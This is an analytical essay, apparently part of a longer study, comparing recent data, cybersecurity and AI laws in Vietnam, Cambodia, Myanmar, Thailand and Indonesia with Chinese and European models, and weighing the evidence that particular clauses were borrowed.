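China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses the same two terms. Its Article 21 requires authorities to draw up catalogues of important data and places stricter controls on core data, which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and major public interests. EU law has no general pair of categories like this. The same Vietnamese ministry had used "important data" in the export clause of its 2017 draft of the Cybersecurity Law, but the assembly did not enact that clause, and the term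 became law only seven years later.

China's 2022 measures on security assessments for data exports are a more detailed match. They define important data by the danger to national security, the economy, social stability, and public health and safety. Vietnam's definition lists the same interests in the same order and adds defence and foreign affairs. The numerical thresholds match too. China's measures required an assessment from companies that held personal information on more than a million people and sent any of it abroad, and from companies that had exported data on 100,000 people or sensitive data on 10,000.

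*Demystifying Vietnam's New Laws Regulating Data and Navigating Key Compliance for Businesses*, a guide by the law firm CMS, sets out Vietnam's 2025 list. Basic data on 100,000 citizens, or sensitive data on 10,000, count as important. Basic data on a million citizens, or sensitive data on 100,000, count as core. China used the same numbers to decide who needed an assessment, whereas Vietnam uses them to classify data. Round numbers can match by chance, but together with the shared terms and the order of the definition, these make independent drafting unlikely. CMS describes Vietnam as "taking a similar approach to China" but does not set out the parallels.

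The Data Law nevertheless restricts data exports less than China's rules do. A company that wants to send core data abroad needs approval from the Ministry of Public Security, or from the defence ministry for military data. For important data, it only has to assess the risks itself and send the assessment file to the ministry within 15 days after the transfer. China requires a government assessment before important data leave the country.

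Other similarities are weaker evidence of Chinese influence. Article 7 lets Vietnamese authorities decide whether to answer foreign courts and police who request Vietnamese data. China's Article 36 has a comparable rule, but the GDPR also restricts such transfers. Article 18 lets the government demand data without data subjects' consent in emergencies and when national security is threatened. The EU's Data Act also allows public bodies to demand companies' data in emergencies, though Vietnam's national security ground is broader.

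*The PRC’s Evolving Cyber Laws and Implications for Southeast Asia’s Digital Economy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, claims that recent Vietnamese laws mirror China's requirements on data localisation and government oversight, but it names no Vietnamese statute and compares no clauses. The Data Law fits the claim about oversight better than the claim about localisation. The security ministry reviews transfers of core and important data, but Article 14 lets private owners decide how to store their other data. The commentary also says that security concerns and the wish to build local digital industries often drive such policies, which weakens its suggestion that Vietnam was following China.

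Drafts of the Data Security Law first moved closer to China's approach, then moved away from some of its terms. In July, MLex (2026) reported on a draft that classified data as ordinary, internal, important or core. It would ban exports of core data and require the security ministry's approval for exports of important data. Later that month, the ministry kept the four categories despite complaints that the bill overlapped with existing laws, according to MLex's *Vietnam issues draft data security law for consultation* (2026).

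The final law sorts data into five numbered levels by how much harm a breach could do. VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) explains that data in the top level cannot leave Vietnam unless the prime minister or another law permits it. Security authorities assess proposed transfers of data in the top two levels.

### Does the drafting ministry explain the difference?

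The AI Law and the Data Law fit the idea that each ministry has its own foreign model, but the Personal Data Protection Law fits it less neatly. The security ministry drafted it, and its minister, Luong Tam Quang, asked deputies to pass it in one session instead of two, as CAND's *Minster Luong Tam Quang explains Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) reports. Yet much of the law's structure is European. It distinguishes "controllers", who decide how to use data, from "processors", who handle data for them. Companies must report serious breaches within 72 hours, as under the GDPR. China's personal information law uses different terms for the two roles and requires companies to report breaches immediately.

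Other parts look less European. Companies must send their impact assessments to the data protection agency, which is part of the Ministry of Public Security, within 60 days of starting to process data. The GDPR requires an independent regulator and usually doesn't require companies to submit their assessments. *Vietnam’s Data-Localization Regulation*, a briefing from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, puts the maximum fine for unlawful transfers at 5% of annual revenue. China's law also has a 5% maximum, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

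The security ministry's role explains who gains power under these laws better than it explains where their clauses come from. It receives the files under both the Data Law and the Personal Data Protection Law. It has also gained a role in the science ministry's AI regime. Under Decree 142, it approves the riskiest sandbox tests, including those that use core data, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026). From July 2027, the Data Security Law will require AI systems that act autonomously on more sensitive data to keep security logs and let people stop them. If tampering with an AI system's data directly threatens national security, security authorities may demand a fix within 72 hours.

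The subject of each law may better explain the choice of model. The EU offers detailed templates for AI and personal data laws, and Vietnam has a trade agreement with the EU and an interest in easier data flows. China offers a template for ranking all data by their importance to national security, and the EU has no comparable one. The same ministry could therefore borrow from Europe for one law and from China for another, though no published drafting record confirms this.

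The five levels in the Data Security Law also complicate the link between the security ministry and Chinese models. Level five covers "exceptionally serious harm to national security", and level four covers serious harm to national security or exceptionally serious harm to public order. China's 2007 rules on protecting information systems define their top two levels in almost the same way. But Vietnam had already adopted a very similar scale for information systems in its 2015 Law on Network Information Security, a year before China passed its Cybersecurity Law. The Ministry of Information and Communications drafted the 2015 law, not the security ministry.

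## Cambodia, Myanmar, Thailand and Indonesia

Critics have also traced internet controls elsewhere in Southeast Asia to China. Cambodia and Thailand each planned to send internet traffic through a single gateway, Myanmar's military restricted tools for evading censorship, and Indonesia signed cybersecurity agreements with Beijing. Some of these countries' contacts with China are better documented than Vietnam's, but few explain why a law contains a particular clause.

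### Cambodia's internet gateway

In February 2021 Cambodia's government issued a sub-decree, a regulation that does not need a vote in parliament, to create a National Internet Gateway. Internet providers, which usually arrange their own connections to foreign networks, would have to route traffic through government-controlled operators. If someone in Phnom Penh opened a foreign news site, the gateway operator could block the request or record which site the person had contacted. Encryption would hide what the person read, but usually not the name of the site.

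ARTICLE 19 (2024) lists the main powers. Article 6 provides for cutting connections that affect national income, security, social order, morality or culture. Articles 14 and 16 let officials keep traffic data for a year and punish companies that do not comply. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, adds that gateway operators must help the authorities collect revenue and must report congestion.

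The closest Chinese parallel to a Cambodian internet gateway is a 1996 regulation that requires international traffic to use state-run channels. China's Great Firewall goes further by filtering that traffic. The gateway would give Cambodia a convenient place to install a similar system, but the government would still have to buy and run the equipment.

There is little evidence that Cambodia took the idea of a national internet gateway from China. Flynn and Phoung (2022), in *Government Confirms Controversial National Internet Gateway Plan Delayed*, report that the telecommunications ministry began studying a gateway in 2019. The ministry rejected the comparison with China, according to The Star's *Cambodia denies new law sets up China-style internet controls* (2021). The government said it had studied models from various countries, but ARTICLE 19 notes that no official has named them and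 speculates that China was one. It also points out that Cambodia's digital government policy for 2022–2035 cites China as a success, though admiring China's online public services is different from copying its internet controls. ARTICLE 19 accepts that secrecy makes it impossible to prove direct Chinese influence on Cambodia's internet laws.

Cambodia's dependence on Chinese equipment is much clearer. Chinese companies supply much of its network. Telecompaper's *Cellcard taps Huawei for USD 300 million digital infrastructure projects in Cambodia* describes another large agreement, covering 5G, fibre-optic cable and data centres. But these networks don't require a national gateway to work.

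Cambodia's government had its own reasons to want a national internet gateway. It said the gateway would strengthen national security and help catch tax fraud, according to the Internet Society's *Cambodia’s National Internet Gateway*. The ruling party had also been suppressing its opponents for years. The Star's *Cambodia’s Internet gateway raises fears of China-style surveillance* (2022) reports that police arrested at least 35 people over online activity in 2021. One was a 16-year-old with autism, who spent nearly six months in jail for comments on Telegram. The authorities could already punish critics, so the gateway would mainly have made it easier to stop people from reading what critics wrote.

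The government postponed the gateway in February 2022, just before it was due to start. An official told AFP that Covid-19 had disrupted the work, in a story carried by SecurityWeek. DW's *Cambodia to implement 'firewall' despite glitches* (2022) also mentions technical problems. The government has since revived the plan. Freedom House's *Cambodia* cites documents from May 2025 that give the job to the ministry and the state-owned company Cambodia Telecom. The report, part of an American pro-democracy organisation's annual survey of internet freedom, still describes the gateway as something the government intends to build.

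### Cambodia's constitution and consultative council

The best evidence that Cambodia has borrowed from China concerns its political institutions. Erie and Lin draw on research by the constitutional scholar Benjamin Lawrence, who compared Article 49 of Cambodia's constitution, as amended in 2018, with Article 54 of China's. The Cambodian article requires citizens to put the national interest first and forbids them to harm it "either directly or indirectly". The Chinese article requires citizens to safeguard the motherland's "security, honor and interests" and not to endanger them. The wording differs, but according to Erie and Lin, no other country's constitution has a prohibition of this kind.

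A rule found in only two countries is stronger evidence of borrowing than a common one such as data localisation, but Lawrence thought it difficult to prove that Cambodia had copied the rule deliberately. The government also had a domestic use for a duty of loyalty to the nation. It had dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017, and the duty gave it another argument against its critics. In February 2018, the month of the amendment, Cambodia's National Assembly also made it a crime to insult the king. Neighbouring Thailand had enforced such a law for decades.

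Hun Sen, then prime minister, also created a Supreme Council for Consultation and Recommendation in 2018. It meets twice a year to advise the prime minister on issues such as land disputes and corruption, and by 2019 it had 30 members from 15 parties. China's People's Political Consultative Conference similarly gives approved parties and minority leaders an advisory role without letting them compete for power. Two leading members of the Cambodian council made this comparison when Lawrence interviewed them in 2019, and another told Chinese state media that the two bodies had similar roles. Erie and Lin consider direct borrowing more likely for the council than for the constitution, although members may have noticed the similarity only after the council existed.

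Even after these two changes, China is not Cambodia's main legal model. Cambodia has a French-style civil law system and, as Erie and Lin point out, has also taken law from Japan, Singapore, Thailand and the English-speaking countries. They attribute its choices more to picking what is useful from different donors than to Chinese dominance. Unlike in Vietnam, there has been little public resistance in Cambodia to borrowing law from China.

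### Myanmar's law on VPNs and user data

Myanmar's armed forces overthrew an elected government in February 2021. Their ruling body, the State Administration Council, enacted the *Cybersecurity Law* (2025) on 1 January 2025, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Myanmar Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2025) reports that it came into force on 30 July. The law allows the authorities to punish Myanmar citizens for offences they commit abroad.

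The best-known provision of Myanmar's 2025 cybersecurity law concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another server. Someone in Yangon can use one to reach Facebook because the local internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. TechRadar's *Myanmar enforces new cybersecurity law* (2025) says that people who use a VPN without approval risk up to six months in prison. But *Cyber Security Law 2025 Establishes a Framework for Digital Security and Governance*, by the law firm VDB Loi, says that Section 44 requires approval for anyone setting up a VPN or providing VPN services. On that reading, a VPN company's customers don't need approval themselves. VDB Loi's narrower account is probably more reliable because it cites the specific section.

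China has had a similar rule since January 2017, when its industry ministry barred companies from setting up or leasing VPNs for cross-border business without approval from the telecoms authorities. But Russia also passed a law against unapproved VPNs that year, and any government that blocks websites has a reason to restrict the tools that get around the blocks. The similarity alone is therefore not enough to tell which country Myanmar's drafters had in mind.

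The rules on user data differ more from China's. Section 33 requires digital platforms to keep personal information and usage records for three years, while China's 2017 law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Section 34 gives authorised bodies access on written request, a rule closer to Article 26 of Vietnam's 2018 law. None of these similarities is specific enough to show copying.

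The military's motives are easier to trace. Human Rights Myanmar, a local advocacy organisation, reports that soldiers raided telecoms companies hours before the coup and ordered them to shut down the internet, and to restore it only after blocking a list of sites that included social networks and independent media. Within about ten days, the new regime circulated a first draft of a cybersecurity law. The military said the final law would protect national sovereignty and stability and help prosecute cybercrime. It was also fighting a civil war against opponents who organised and published online.

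Freedom House's *Myanmar* records that the military authorities blocked major VPNs and the messaging app Signal in June and July 2024, six months before they enacted the law. The law gave existing controls a legal basis and added duties for companies.

China's well-documented role in those controls concerns technology. Justice For Myanmar reports that China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling the regime's surveillance. According to the report, which relies on leaked Geedge files reviewed by a group of media and human rights organisations, the company supplied hardware, software, training and support. Justice For Myanmar says Geedge's system can follow an individual's network traffic and locate mobile subscribers in real time. Freedom House says that more than a dozen telecoms and internet companies had installed surveillance and censorship technology for the military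 by 2024.

The equipment uses deep packet inspection, which examines data passing through a network and can recognise VPN traffic by its patterns. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) attributes the VPN block to this equipment and says it moved the country "from basic to advanced digital repression". The leaked files are therefore strong evidence of how Myanmar came to censor the internet as it does, but not evidence that Chinese advisers helped write Section 44.

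### Thailand's abandoned gateway and its 2019 Act

Thailand proposed a single internet gateway six years before Cambodia issued its sub-decree. In August 2015, the cabinet of the military government that had taken power in a 2014 coup told officials to speed up the plan. The government wanted to control access to inappropriate websites and the flow of information from abroad. Businesses feared slower connections, more than 100,000 people signed a petition, and protesters overloaded government websites by repeatedly reloading them. In October, the government said it was dropping the plan.

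Critics immediately compared the junta's plan for a single internet gateway with China's Great Firewall, but Thailand had its own precedent. A state telecoms company had controlled the country's international internet gateway until the regulator opened the market in the mid-2000s. The junta could have wanted to regain that control without any advice from Beijing. The idea persisted after the 2015 protests, and the Internet Society warned that Thailand had considered a measure like Cambodia's.

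Thailand's Cybersecurity Act, which the junta's appointed legislature passed in February 2019, has less in common with Chinese law. It requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, to meet security standards and report attacks. It grades threats as non-critical, critical or crisis-level. For a critical threat, officials generally need a court order to enter premises or copy data, but in a crisis they may act first and inform the court afterwards.

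China's law also protects critical systems and gives the state broad emergency powers, but Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 similarly combines duties for critical systems with stronger powers for serious incidents. Thailand's Act lacks the features that make China's law distinctive: a general rule on storing data within the country, real-name registration and a list of banned political content. The Thai Act defines a cyber threat as an attempt to harm computer systems or data, although critics feared that officials would stretch "data" to cover speech.

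Thai authorities had little need for a new law to punish speech. The Computer Crime Act of 2007, passed by an earlier military-appointed legislature, allows prosecutions for false information online and lets courts order websites blocked. Section 112 of the criminal code punishes insults to the king and his close family with three to 15 years in prison for each offence. In January 2021 a court sentenced Anchan Preelert, a former civil servant, to 43 and a half years for sharing audio clips that criticised the monarchy. She had posted them in 2014 and 2015, before the Cybersecurity Act existed.

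Thailand's reputation comes more from these prosecutions than from the Act. The Diplomat's *Report Details Declining Internet Freedoms in Southeast Asia* (2022) attributes the country's "not free" rating from Freedom House to the royal-insult law. Two years later the score was still 39 out of 100, and The Diplomat (2024) again cited prosecutions for online comments.

ARTICLE 19 gives China a larger role and says that cooperation agreements after Thailand's 2014 coup led to a range of cybercrime and cybersecurity laws, but it accepts that the country's democratic decline began before the Digital Silk Road. The agreements may have helped Thai agencies with training and technology. But Thailand already had its main tools for prosecuting online speech, and the Act passed after the agreements does not closely follow China's text.

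### Indonesia's agreements and its data law

Indonesia, a democracy, has the best-documented formal ties with China's internet authorities of the four countries. ARTICLE 19 (2025) describes a 2017 agreement between Indonesia's national cyber agency, BSSN, and China's emergency response centre for computer networks. The agreement covered training and information about threats, and endorsed respect for cyber sovereignty. In January 2021 BSSN signed another agreement, this one with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. ARTICLE 19 calls this China's first cybersecurity pact with a foreign country, which seems to conflict with its own account of the 2017 agreement.

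Huawei has trained Indonesian officials in 5G security and in responding to cyberattacks. It also worked with the president's staff office on a plan to train 100,000 people over five years, and gave employees of Telkomsel, the largest mobile operator, 200 days of courses. ARTICLE 19 says that the agreement with the Chinese regulator led to Huawei's partnership with BSSN, but it dates the start of the partnership to 2019, two years before the agreement. The training could make Indonesian agencies more dependent on Huawei's products and more familiar with Chinese practice, but neither effect would show that it changed any law.

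ARTICLE 19 cites the 2022 Personal Data Protection Law as evidence of a policy shift linked to China. It says, however, that the law "does not necessarily represent a direct shift" towards China's model and was also motivated by concerns about foreign influence, including threats from China. It still concludes that the law reflects a wish to emulate China's approach to cyber sovereignty.

The law's text gives that conclusion little support. Like the GDPR, the law separates controllers from processors, sets out several legal grounds for using personal data and requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Controllers must report breaches within three days, matching the GDPR's 72 hours. Companies may send data to countries with equal or better protection. For other countries, they need binding safeguards or, failing that, the person's consent. These transfer rules follow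 the European approach, and the law has no equivalent of China's government security assessment.

Indonesia's record on data localisation also suggests that it was not following China. A 2012 regulation required operators of electronic public services to keep their data centres in the country, four years before China adopted its Cybersecurity Law. In 2019, after the first agreement with China, Indonesia loosened the rule to let most private companies store data abroad.

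Indonesia's rules on online content come closer to Chinese practice. A 2020 ministerial regulation requires online platforms to register with the government and remove prohibited material within 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases. However, Germany had already set a 24-hour limit for plainly illegal posts in 2017, and Indonesia issued its regulation two months before BSSN signed the agreement with China's regulator.

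Indonesia's government has been slow to apply the data law. ARTICLE 19 found that the government had not yet set up the agency to oversee it, and *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026) reports that implementation still lags badly. The government moved much faster to ban children under 16 from having accounts on "high-risk" social media platforms, introducing the ban in March 2026. Officials said platforms had deleted 4.7 million accounts by June. Australia had introduced the world's first such ban only three months before Indonesia did.

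### AI rules across the region

Southeast Asian governments have mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added advice on generative AI in 2025. The guide's recommendations to companies cover internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of AI systems and communication with the people affected. Singapore's model framework, first published in 2019, has the same four headings in the same order, so the clearest borrowing in the region's AI guidance is from an ASEAN member.

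ASEAN has welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, which ARTICLE 19 describes as firmly rooted in digital sovereignty. In October 2024, ASEAN leaders also issued a joint statement with the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Neither step obliges a member to pass a law, and ASEAN has not chosen either country's rules.

Binding rules are a better test of Chinese influence. Vietnam's AI Law, the first in the region, borrows mainly from the EU. Thailand's 2022 draft decree sorted AI systems by risk and banned some uses, like the EU's proposed AI Act. In 2025 Thai officials consulted on a more flexible version, which would let each industry's regulator decide which systems are prohibited or high-risk. It would also let people affected by an AI decision ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

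The Thai proposals, like Vietnam's law, contain none of the distinctively Chinese AI rules, such as a duty to file algorithms with the internet regulator or to uphold the ruling party's values. Existing speech laws could still limit what chatbots say, as in Vietnam. For example, Thailand could apply Section 112 to a company whose chatbot insulted the king.
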